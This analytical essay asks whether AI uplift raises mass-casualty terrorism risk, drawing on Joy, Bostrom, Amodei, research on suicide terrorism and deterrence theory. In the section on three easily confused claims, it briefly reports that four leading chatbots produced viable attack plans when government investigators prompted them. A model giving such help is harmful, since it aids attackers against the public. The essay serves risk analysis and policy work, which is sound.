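# Religiously Motivated Attackers, Deterrence and Whether AI Makes Mass-Casualty Attacks Easier

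## What is the worry about AI and attackers who do not fear death?

A small number of people want to kill on a large scale and accept or even seek their own death in doing so. The worry is that artificial intelligence may give them the technical skill they have so far lacked. The men who hijacked four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001 spent a long time preparing an attack that none of them could survive, gave religious reasons for it, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Governments have asked ever since what such attackers would do with something more destructive than an airliner. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the question more pressing because they answer technical questions and can coach a user through a long task.

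The argument behind the worry has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some actors want mass death and do not value their own survival.
2. Threats of punishment therefore do not restrain them.
3. Lack of ability has restrained them.
4. AI supplies ability.

So the danger rises.

### What the terms mean

A mass-casualty attack is meant to kill or injure very many people. One example is the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, in which Omar Mateen killed 49 people. Mateen was also a lone actor, a person who plans and attacks without direction from a group. The Islamic State inspired him, but no terrorist group had trained him, according to Peter Bergen (2026), writing for CTC at West Point, a US military research centre on terrorism.

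A religiously motivated attacker is a person or group whose stated reasons and aims for violence are mainly religious, such as the Islamic State supporter who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. The term applies to violent movements from several religious traditions and is not a claim about believers in general. An apocalyptic group expects the present world to end soon and may think it should help cause that end. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

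Two terms describe how such people choose. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that suit one's goals, whatever those goals are. A burglar who picks the unlocked house is rational in this sense. A sacred value is one its holder refuses to trade for money, safety or other material gain, as when a family will not sell an ancestral burial ground at any price.

Premise 2 is only about deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening to hurt whoever commits it afterwards, as prison sentences do for murder. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as steel posts do at the entrance to a pedestrian street.

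CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and Aum's were chemical. Making CBRN weapons takes both written information and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people gain by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. For example, a baker can learn to feel when dough is ready, which someone who has only read the recipe may not be able to do.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available sources, such as web search. If a beginner can mend a bicycle in an hour with a chatbot and in two hours with a search engine, the uplift is the hour saved. A chatbot that only repeats what the search engine finds provides no uplift. Safeguards are measures that stop an AI system from giving dangerous help, such as filters, account bans and training the model to refuse to discuss how to make a weapon. An open-weight model is an AI model,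 such as Meta's Llama, that its maker publishes as a file. Anyone with enough computing power can run it, and the maker cannot recall it.

### Joy, Bostrom and Amodei

The idea that knowledge could enable individuals to kill on a mass scale predates chatbots. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, raised it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired*. He wrote that in the twentieth century, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would require neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and wrote of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals."

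Joy came closest to premise 3 in an aside about Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Kaczynski had the motive and a first-rate mind, but the wrong training. Joy's main fear, though, was that engineered organisms and tiny machines would copy themselves out of control, not that AI would teach killers. Joy was also early in claiming that these abuses were already within the reach of small groups in 2000. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the letter attacks of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government biological weapons researcher.

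The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the clearest statement of premise 2 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb out of everyday materials, and argued that cities would not last long because of the "apocalyptic residual", his term for actors who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves." He reasoned that human characters and circumstances vary so much that for almost any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as motives, but does not name religion.

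Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable fraction, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Nobody has measured this, and Bostrom does not claim to have. His conclusion that deterrence is inadequate applies only to "sufficiently destructive technologies", and he sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A threat that stops 99 attackers in 100 would still fail against a weapon that could do that, but it would prevent nearly all the deaths from a weapon that kills hundreds. Premise 2 therefore matters most for attacks on the largest scale, which no terrorist has yet come close to carrying out.

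Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to bring civilisation down. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands. Suppose it is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Halving the number of would-be attackers moves it by about 0.3 of a step, so the risk falls by about a tenth if the range spans three steps and by about a twentieth if it spans six.

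Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and extends the argument to language models. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a great deal to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner a virologist's abilities.

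This would matter because the number of people both able and willing to attack is the number able multiplied by the share of them who are willing. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, by Transformer's count. As a rough illustration, if one in a million were willing to attack, the expected number of willing people among a year's graduates would be about 0.01. If 100 million people had the same ability and were equally willing, the expected number would be 100. It would be higher if, as Amodei suspects, the newly able people were more willing than the PhDs.

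The same calculation makes the rarity of biological attacks less reassuring. Transformer notes that such attacks are extremely rare although many people have the training, and quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University: "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." That is true, and it is a good reason to study motive apart from ability. But 25 years of American PhDs at that rate come to about 250,000 people, and if one person in a million were willing to attack, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.25. We would therefore expect attacks by trained biologists to be rare whether Bostrom's guess is right or the true figure is far lower.

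A more awkward fact for Amodei is that terrorists are often well educated. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks, Bergen and Swati Pandey found that every mastermind had a university degree, that more than half of the attackers had attended university, and that more than half of those had studied science or technology. Amodei replies in a footnote that this is a selection effect. If a successful attack demands high ability, the people who succeed will have it, however rare it is among those who would like to try. The reply fits Bergen and Pandey's sample, which consists of people behind successful attacks, but it does not rule out the simpler reading that some violent movements attract educated people. On that reading, the person to worry about is the militant engineer rather than the loner. Such an engineer has patience and technical training, but not in biology,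 and Amodei does think models are nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a science or engineering degree in another field through the whole process.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI to kill on a large scale may not want to use a biological weapon. Such a weapon may infect its user, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't appeal to someone with fantasies of armed combat. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience. Amodei accepts all this but calls it "very flimsy protection to rely on", partly because ideologically motivated terrorists do have the patience, as the 9/11 hijackers did. Religiously motivated attackers are not the essay's main subject, but they matter to its argument because they may persist where a disturbed individual would give up. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely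 to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years.

By 2026, AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States were treating a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asking the US Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. The signatories see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which have kept bad actors from biological weapons will erode. They also call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and stress that the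 case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, so signing the letter does not imply agreement with premise 4.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Public discussion often conflates three things AI might do: help with ordinary attacks, help with CBRN weapons, and create more people who want to attack. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting it held alongside the UN General Assembly, goes from extremist propaganda to attack planning to CBRN risks in a few sentences. Each risk may be real, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

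The claim that AI helps attackers has the most direct support for ordinary attacks, those using guns, vehicles and conventional explosives. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Antonia Juelich that they began using AI years ago (*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Juelich also cites a November 2026 finding by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that four leading chatbots produced viable attack plans when its investigators prompted them. But Bergen, who discusses Juelich's interviews with 27 former members, notes that none of the activity they described involved weapons of mass destruction. Lack of ability was also never the main obstacle to ordinary attacks. Driving a vehicle into a crowd takes little skill, so the four-premise argument, which depends on the attacker lacking a skill, applies less to these attacks.

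The argument is mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because determined groups have sought them and largely failed to master them. A chatbot that improves a raid or a bombing may be of little use in a laboratory, where tacit knowledge matters more.

The claim about recruitment concerns the size of the group in premise 1. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, does not expect AI to transform terrorism overnight and thinks it is more likely to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. How much extra recruits matter depends on the weapon. Doubling the number of people willing to attack with a truck would roughly double the number of truck attacks. For the civilisation-ending weapons in Bostrom's paper, doubling the number of willing attackers would add only a little to the risk, by the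 same reasoning as for halving it.

### Testing the premises one at a time

Each of the four premises is a factual claim that needs its own kind of evidence. Testing Premise 1 means comparing what attackers and their leaders say they want with the targets and weapons they choose. A group may praise martyrdom but still want territory, followers and a future, and killing millions of people might not help it get them.

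The "therefore" in premise 2 does not strictly follow, because someone who accepts death may still dread failure, or reprisals against relatives or the movement. In November 2001, two months after his followers deliberately died in the September 11 attacks, Usama bin Ladin told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Bergen thinks the related boast about nuclear material was almost certainly false. But even a bluff would suggest that bin Ladin was not indifferent to threats.

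Premise 3 is hard to assess because it is difficult to tell whether attackers were unable to build weapons of mass destruction or preferred other weapons. Bergen concludes from the record that terrorists failed to build true weapons of mass destruction because the barriers were so high. But the same article observes that Mateen, with guns and no training from a terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the expert behind the 2001 anthrax letters. An attacker who concludes that guns are more effective will not bother with biology, and the lack of biological attacks will then reflect a choice that AI may not change. Failed attempts are therefore better evidence for premise 3 than the absence of attempts.

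Only premise 4 is well suited to experiment. Researchers can give one group of beginners a chatbot and another group only the internet, then compare how they do. Such a trial can provide evidence about what AI adds to a willing person's skill. But because the volunteers do not want to kill anyone, it cannot show whether someone who wants mass death would put in the months of work that Amodei has in mind.

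## Are religiously motivated attackers irrational?

People who call suicide attackers irrational may mean that the attackers are mentally ill, that they choose methods that cannot achieve their goals, or that their goals make no sense to anyone else. One of these can be true without the others. Someone with severe delusions may be unable to plan a trip across town. A healthy, clever person may misjudge the odds and back a hopeless scheme. Another may have a workable plan for something most people cannot imagine wanting, such as hastening the end of the world. The difference matters when assessing the risk from AI, because expert advice could greatly help a capable planner with terrible aims but is of little use to someone who cannot plan.

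The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), distinguished instrumental rationality from value rationality, which means doing something because duty, honour or God requires it, whatever the chances of success. A pacifist who goes to prison rather than fight is value-rational. Weber allowed for mixtures, in which people choose an end out of conviction and then calculate how to achieve it. The pacifist, for example, may still hire the best lawyer available. Much of the dispute about suicide attackers is over whether this mixed description fits anyone involved in an attack and, if so, whom.

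### Suicide attacks as strategy

Martha Crenshaw (1981), in *The Causes of Terrorism*, treated the terrorist organisation as a "basically rational actor", meaning that it has consistent values and beliefs and uses violence as a logical way to advance them. An outsider can therefore roughly reconstruct its reasoning. It may want publicity, a brutal government response that drives the public to support it, or discipline among its members. To a weak and impatient group, terrorism seems quick and seems to require few resources.

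Crenshaw thought some groups reasoned better than others. The leaders of Narodnaya Volya, the Russian revolutionaries who assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881, had no detailed idea of how killing him would make his successor liberalise. She suspected that millenarians, who expect a wholly new age, may focus so much on the future that they "lose sight of the present", but she had in mind secular groups such as West Germany's Red Army Faction. She used historical cases to illustrate her account rather than test it, and she studied terrorism as a part of secular politics, so applying her account to people who kill for God means extending it.

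Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, searched world news reports for every suicide attack from 1980 to 2001 and found 188. Of these, 179 (95 per cent) belonged to 16 organised campaigns, and nine were isolated. In his reading, a major aim of every campaign was to force a democratic state to withdraw its forces from land the attackers considered their own. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka carried out 75 of the attacks, more than any other group. They recruited from a mainly Hindu population and had a partly Marxist-Leninist ideology.

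The best evidence that religiously motivated attackers calculate is the timing of bombings by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, in 1995, which rage or devotion alone would not explain. In the spring and early summer, Hamas held back its bombers while the Palestine Liberation Organization negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. The bombings resumed in July, when Hamas leaders decided that Israel was stalling, and ended after Israel sped up the withdrawal. One of the leaders, Mahmud al-Zahar, said, "We must calculate the benefit and cost of continued armed operations."

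Pape claims only that the leaders of suicide campaigns are rational. He allows that many of the bombers may be irrational or fanatical, and argues that their leaders exploit this, because attackers who die willingly show the enemy that threats will not stop the next ones. By his account, some concession followed six of the 11 campaigns that had ended by 2001, so leaders had reason to think the tactic worked.

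These data are poorly suited to explaining why groups choose suicide attacks, because they include only suicide attacks. *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) showed how little anyone can infer from them. Pape had counted 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period, of which 188 were suicide attacks and 3,967 were not. His critics attributed 113 of the suicide attacks to religious extremists and the other 75 to the Tamil Tigers. If none of the 3,967 other attacks was religious, then every religious attack was a suicide attack, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the rest, and religion would look like an overwhelming cause of suicide attacks. If all 3,967 were religious, then fewer than 3 per cent of religious attacks were suicide attacks, compared with all 75 of the non-religious ones, and religion would look like a powerful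 restraint. Pape's data are consistent with both cases, and they leave about as wide a range for the effect of foreign occupation.

Pape (2008), in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, called the charge of sample bias "simply wrong". He had collected every suicide attack, so in his view there was no sample to be biased. Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism* reproduces a passage in which he adds that his 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, did compare cases with and without suicide attacks. He also argued that suicide terrorism does not occur without occupation. In a letter to a Chicago student newspaper, Pape put the odds of his result arising by chance at less than 1 in 55,000, assuming occupation and its absence were equally likely.

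In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues applied Pape's reasoning to a different case. A medical examiner finds that all 16 people who died last week drank water, calculates that a coin would almost never come up heads 16 times in a row, and suspects the water. They also pointed out that anyone using Pape's method in 1986 would have concluded that only Shia extremists carried out suicide attacks, a year before the Tamil Tigers began carrying them out. And they counted 50 suicide attacks from July 2003 onwards in Pakistan, which was neither a democracy nor occupied by one.

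Critics are right that Pape's 2003 data cannot show whether occupation or religion does more to produce suicide attacks. But the data can show that these attacks came in organised campaigns, which leaders started and stopped for political reasons, because that finding concerns only suicide attacks and needs no comparison group. It still holds, at least for the years before the Iraq war and the Islamic State. It also allows religion a larger role than Pape's argument suggests, since a movement can calculate carefully in pursuit of a religious end. Martin Kramer (2005), in *Suicide Terrorism*, objected that Pape had left out the moral logic that religion supplies. Pape partly concedes this in his article, where he notes that religious justifications which match a community's beliefs raise the standing of martyrs and make it more plausible that others will follow them.

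### Why strict religious groups are hard to betray

Leaders who act rationally still need followers who will not betray them. One theory holds that strict religion helps with this, regardless of what its members believe. It began with the question of why anyone would join a peaceful sect that bans ordinary pleasures and demands painful sacrifices, which the economist Laurence Iannaccone took up in 1992. *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (Berman and Laitin, 2008) extended his answer to violent groups.

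In this theory, a sect works like a club. Where the state is weak, a religious community may run its own schools, clinics and welfare, largely with its members' unpaid time. Some people would like to use these services without putting in the hours. So the club requires members to make a large sacrifice they cannot recover, such as spending years on religious study that leads to no job. People with good prospects elsewhere give up much more by doing this than people with few prospects, so the requirement keeps out those who would take the benefits and drift away. Bans on certain foods, clothes or entertainment make life outside the club less attractive, so members spend more of their time within it. Iannaccone tested the idea on Christian denominations and found that the stricter ones provided more for their members. Berman applied it to ultra-Orthodox Jews.

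A violent conspiracy has a special weakness, which is that one informer can ruin it. In simplified form, a conspirator in Berman and Laitin's model stays loyal as long as

S + G > R + W

where S is the value of the club's services, G is what the conspirator gains from a successful attack, R is the reward for informing and W is what the conspirator could earn outside. Take some made-up numbers. If S and G together are worth 60 and W is 20, any reward above 40 will buy a betrayal. Now let better services raise S and G to 80, and let the entry price exclude everyone who could earn more than 5 outside. The reward has to exceed 75. Because governments will pay more to save a more valuable target, a group with loyal members can attempt attacks that would tempt the members of another group to inform.

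Berman and Laitin use the same reasoning to explain when groups resort to suicide attacks. A suicide attack loses the group a committed member, so leaders should accept it only where defences are strong and a captured attacker could expose everyone else. Palestinian attacks between September 2000 and July 2003 fit this well. In the West Bank and Gaza, where Israeli targets were exposed, there were 17,405 attacks of all kinds, and suicide attackers killed eight people. Inside Israel, which was much harder to reach, there were only 730 attacks, but suicide attackers killed 401 people. Hamas also used conventional means when it fought the weaker forces of the Palestinian Authority in Gaza in 2007. Choosing tactics this way is instrumentally rational, whatever one thinks of the goal.

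The evidence that clubs matter more than theology is weaker. Berman and Laitin compare Hamas with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which has much the same beliefs about holy war but no welfare network. Hamas killed 5.9 people per attack and Islamic Jihad 2.9. Iannaccone and Berman, in *Religious extremism*, also challenge explanations that stress militant theology. But only two of the groups compared, Hamas and Hezbollah, ran social services, and they may have differed from their rivals in other ways, such as funding and size. The Tamil Tigers, who carried out the most suicide attacks of the period, were not a religious club.

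The model also does little to explain why someone would volunteer to die. Berman and Laitin assume that a few volunteers can always be found, and suggest three beliefs that could make the act rational for them: that it brings a reward in the afterlife, a benefit to family or nation, or complete union with the group. The second usually requires overestimating what one attack can achieve. The 9/11 hijackers, for instance, may have thought they would help topple the Saudi government.

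The club model also does not apply to a lone actor, who has no accomplices who could inform on the plot. Berman and Laitin, writing in 2008, did not consider how AI could affect the risk of betrayal. If an AI system replaced some of the specialists in a plot, fewer people could betray it, and the loyalty that strict groups work hard to secure would matter less.

### Groups that keep losing

In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Max Abrahms (2008) argues that terrorists do not behave like people who mainly want political results. Good strategists should succeed at least occasionally, but in an earlier study of 28 well-known campaigns, he had found that none achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Abrahms adds six other puzzles. Terrorist groups do not wait until peaceful methods have failed, and they reject compromises that offer them much of what they demand. Their political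 platforms keep changing. They generally attack anonymously, so the target government has nobody to make concessions to. They fight rivals who share their platform, and they resist disbanding even after their grievances have been resolved.

Abrahms's explanation is that terrorists are "rational people" who turn to terrorism mainly for the close bonds it gives them with their comrades. Although critics of the strategic account often cite him, he does not think terrorists are irrational, only that they are pursuing something other than what their manifestos demand. On his account, an organisation can give its members what they want even if it never achieves its stated goals.

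Abrahms's finding of total failure seems to contradict Pape's finding of concessions, but much of the conflict comes from what each man counts. Pape counts partial concessions as successes and includes attacks on soldiers, such as Hezbollah's 1983 campaign, after which American and French forces left Lebanon. Abrahms asks whether groups achieved their stated platforms, and he classes campaigns against military targets as guerrilla warfare. They do disagree about Hamas. Pape links its attacks in 1994 and 1995 to partial Israeli withdrawals, but Hamas was demanding far more, so it failed by Abrahms's standard.

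In a published reply, *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) argue that all seven puzzles make strategic sense in light of a group's internal politics, particularly relations between leaders and followers. For example, a leader who rejects a generous offer may be preventing a split. Crenshaw had already observed that leaders must satisfy followers who want revenge or action. This is a fair answer, but an analyst who invokes enough internal politics can make almost any behaviour look strategic. Abrahms's own later paper, *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), reports that operatives become more inclined to attack civilians the further they are from the leadership. If such attacks tend to backfire, as he believes, lower-level members show poorer judgement than their leaders.

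Repeated failure is some evidence that attackers' methods don't serve their goals, but it is weak evidence that they can't reason. Crenshaw (1985), in *Ideological and Psychological Factors in International Terrorism*, observed that terrorist organisations act on a subjective view of the world, coloured by their beliefs and memories. People with a distorted picture of their enemy can plan a bombing competently and still be wrong about what it will achieve. Abrahms's test is also hard to apply to religiously motivated attackers, because it measures success against a political platform. Someone who regards the attack itself as obedience to God has succeeded, by their own standard, once they carry it out, even if no government gives way.

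### When offering money makes things worse

The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges have studied such commitments in experiments on sacred values. Ginges, Atran and colleagues published the best known of these in 2007 as *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*. One of their samples was 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, surveyed in 2005, shortly before Israel withdrew from Gaza. About 46 per cent treated the Land of Israel as a sacred value, saying that no benefit, however great, could justify giving up part of it.

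The researchers gave the settlers different versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One gave up land in return for peace, and another added a material benefit to the same deal. Settlers who held the land sacred responded to the second version with more anger and more support for violent opposition, even though anyone weighing costs and benefits should find it at least as good as the first. Their opposition softened when the added term was instead a symbolic concession by the Palestinians over something sacred to Palestinians. The researchers found the same pattern among Palestinian refugees and students whose own sacred values were at stake.

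The participants were ordinary people responding to hypothetical deals, and few of them would ever attack anyone. Still, the experiment helps separate value rationality from confusion. The settlers understood the offer and took the money as an insult. They were also open to another kind of persuasion, which the researchers could predict. A person may therefore be unmoved by bribes, and perhaps by some threats, while reasoning clearly about everything else.

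### Were the bombers suicidal?

Most researchers long ago gave up the idea that terrorists are mad. Crenshaw wrote that the "outstanding common characteristic of terrorists is their normality", though she admitted that the data were limited. Part of her evidence was a psychiatrist's examination of only four members of the Red Army Faction. SSRC's *The Psychology of Terrorism* argues that members of an underground cell, who depend on one another for their lives, would not want a comrade who was out of touch with reality. Boris Savinkov, who led the assassination squad of Russia's Socialist-Revolutionary party, tried to discourage a recruit whom he suspected of wanting adventure, explaining that most of the work was tedious observation.

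People who volunteer to die could still be an exception. Berman and Laitin rely on the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari's interviews with Palestinians who had failed in suicide attacks and with attackers' families. They report that all the attackers were psychologically healthy and that none named religion or paradise as the main motive. But Merari and his colleagues later assessed 15 would-be suicide bombers in Israeli custody, together with 12 other militants and 14 organisers of suicide attacks, and found that eight of the 15 had depressive tendencies and six had suicidal tendencies. None of the organisers or other militants seemed suicidal.

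In *The Myth of Martyrdom* (2013), the criminologist Adam Lankford argued that many suicide attackers were suicidal in the ordinary sense. He listed more than 130 who had recognised risk factors for suicide, such as depression or a recent personal crisis. In a community that condemns suicide but honours martyrs, he argued, an attack lets a person die without disgrace. He saw the religious reasons as largely a cover for wanting to die, though the attackers themselves sometimes believe them.

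The sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj replied to the claim that Palestinian bombers were suicidal. They had interviewed relatives and friends of dead bombers and found little sign of depression. They also doubted how much anyone could learn from 15 prisoners, since prison is itself depressing and people whose attacks failed may differ from those who went through with them. But families have good reason to remember a bomber as a martyr rather than a suicide. Lankford's list of attackers with troubled lives has a weakness similar to the one Ashworth and colleagues found in Pape's data. Without a comparison group, it cannot show that attackers are more troubled than their neighbours, and in a war zone many people have lost a relative or been injured. Merari's study is better evidence because it had comparison groups. It suggests that some bombers want to die for personal reasons, but it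 is too small to show how many.

Mental illness is a more plausible explanation for attacks by lone actors. In a 2015 study, Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone actors with a matched set of terrorists who belonged to groups. About 32 per cent of the lone actors had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3 per cent of the group members. Groups can turn away unstable recruits, which may help explain the difference. Even so, about two-thirds of the lone actors had no known illness, and a diagnosis does not rule out patient planning. A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, with paranoid schizophrenia, yet he had built bombs and evaded the FBI for years.

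### Leaders, members and the people who die

Much of the disagreement arises because these researchers are describing different people. Pape describes the leaders, Berman and Laitin mainly the operatives who work with the bomber, Abrahms the members who stay for the friendships, and Lankford the attackers who die.

Little evidence suggests that leaders of organised groups are mentally ill or unable to choose effective tactics. They time attacks, match weapons to targets and select their recruits. If Abrahms is even roughly right, their political judgement is much worse than their tactical judgement. Some also pursue aims that no concession could satisfy, but this makes them irrational only in the sense that outsiders cannot share those aims. Ordinary members also seem mentally normal, and loyalty to friends may explain their conduct better than strategy or religious teaching.

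Attackers who die in organised attacks are the hardest to classify. Many are probably value-rational, and some are probably suicidal. They do not need to be strategists, because other people choose the target and supply the weapon. Lone actors must do both themselves, and mental illness is most common among them. Working alone and being mentally ill have probably limited what many of them could do, and competent outside help would increase their capabilities the most.

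The strategic account is weakest when applied to apocalyptic groups. Pape described the campaigns he studied as being about territory, and Hamas and Hezbollah had communities to protect and elections to fight. A leader who expects the world to end soon, and welcomes it, may plan as carefully as Hamas did in 1995 but have no comparable reason to stop.

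## Can people who accept death be deterred?

After 11 September 2001, the American government decided that people who accept death could not be deterred. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 stated that traditional deterrence would fail against enemies who seek martyrdom and have no state to protect. Bush was still making this argument in 2006, as the political scientist Alex Wilner recounts in *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015). Wilner accepts that deterrence cannot cure terrorism but thinks Bush gave up on it too early. The hijackers were beyond punishment, but many of the people who had paid for their flying lessons and sheltered their leaders hoped to stay alive, so threats might have deterred them.

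### What a threat needs in order to work

During the Cold War, the United States tried to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling treated such threats as bargaining, in which a state gets what it wants by holding back harm it could inflict. The threat therefore has to come with a promise not to attack if the opponent complies, because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to show restraint.

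To deter a Soviet attack, Washington had to know who had attacked, which was easy when the missiles and tanks would come from Soviet territory. It had to be able to destroy something, such as Soviet cities or the leaders' hold on power, that those leaders valued more than whatever they might gain. They also had to believe that it would do so. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva add a requirement that underlies the others: there must be some outcome that both sides prefer to each doing its worst. If two sides wanted exactly opposite things, Schelling wrote, "we would just proceed to hurt and frustrate each other." Despite their many disagreements, both superpowers preferred a tense peace to nuclear war.

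Cold War strategists paid much less attention to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, attribute this to nuclear weapons. Each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so punishment was the obvious threat and defence seemed secondary. So when people later said that deterrence could not work on terrorists, they usually meant deterrence by punishment.

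The state cannot punish a suicide attacker who dies in the attack, since it cannot try or imprison the dead, even if police identify the attacker within hours.

Lone actors are hard to deter mainly because the government cannot threaten or reassure someone it has never heard of, except through the general criminal law. That law does affect lone actors who want to survive, but it may only make them careful. Kaczynski, for example, took great trouble to avoid prison but kept sending bombs.

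An apocalyptic group is easier to find. It may have buildings, bank accounts and a leader whom the police can arrest. But the state has nothing to offer in return for restraint, because a peaceful future does not appeal to people who want the world to end. If they also believe that a violent clash with the authorities will start the end of the world, a threat of retaliation may even encourage them.

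### The people around the attacker

In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins (2002) studied the problem for a Pentagon research agency within a year of the September 11 attacks. Their task was to identify what al-Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could threaten it. They wanted to broaden the idea of deterrence rather than drop it, though sceptics often quote their verdict that it is "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. They preferred to ask which people in al-Qaeda might refrain from which acts, and under what circumstances, and thought it a mistake to ask whether al-Qaeda can be deterred.

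On this view, al-Qaeda is a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, preachers, foot soldiers and sympathisers. Bin Ladin may have felt he had nothing to lose, but some of his donors lived comfortably and had families, money and reputations to protect. Wilner argued similarly in *Global Counterterrorism* (2008) that groups must recruit, train, arm and fund their followers, and that each of these tasks exposes somebody to pressure.

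The best example comes from *How to Deter Terrorism* (2012) by Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel, who drafted the US government's first policy on deterring terrorist networks while working at the Pentagon in 2005. Several preachers in London had openly called for attacks on the West while living well in expensive districts. After suicide bombers struck the city in July 2005, the British government announced a law against glorifying terrorism, which passed the following March. According to Kroenig and Pavel, prominent preachers then left the country or changed their tone almost immediately. This is good evidence that the threat of prison changed what preachers said in public, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks, since a preacher can emigrate or keep talking in private. Critics also saw the law as a partial ban on free speech.

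Trager and Zagorcheva explain why threats may work better early in a plot. A participant should drop out when

q × C > p × B

where q is the chance of detection and punishment, C is how much the punishment would hurt, p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is what success is worth to the participant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a donor values a successful attack at 50 and would count prison as a loss of 100. At the outset the plot has a 10 per cent chance of success, so backing it is worth 5, and anything over a 5 per cent risk of prison should put the donor off. Once the attackers are in place and the chance has risen to 80 per cent, the risk of prison has to exceed 40 per cent. Early plots are harder to detect, but a small risk goes further against them. The same formula implies that anything which makes success likelier from the start, including better technical advice,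 raises the risk of punishment needed to discourage supporters.

States that help terrorists are the most exposed to retaliation, because they have territory and governments. Davis and Jenkins worried that if al-Qaeda used a CBRN weapon, the United States would have no suitable way to retaliate and no good targets among the terrorists themselves. They proposed threatening any state or organisation that even tolerated such a project. Trager and Zagorcheva also expect this threat to be stronger for larger attacks, since a state that might get away with sponsoring a car bombing could not expect to survive sponsoring a catastrophic attack. But the threat prevents an attack only if the attackers need a state's help. Joy feared that "knowledge-enabled" destruction would not require that help, and a lone actor who needs no donor, recruiter or host escapes nearly all the pressure that this part of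 the theory describes.

Some governments have threatened attackers' relatives instead. Israel used to demolish the homes of suicide bombers' families, and Kroenig and Pavel cite evidence that this prevented some attacks. But they consider retaliation against what terrorists love probably the least convincing of the methods they discuss, partly because most legal systems hold people responsible only for their own acts. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* raises the same objection to deterrent threats more broadly. Trager and Zagorcheva add that threatening families or whole communities may increase support for the terrorists.

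### Threats to territory and to the cause

People who would die for a cause presumably care what happens to it. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore argue that a state can sometimes restrain highly motivated groups by threatening their political aims rather than their lives. Because such groups value those aims so much, even a modest risk to the aims may deter them.

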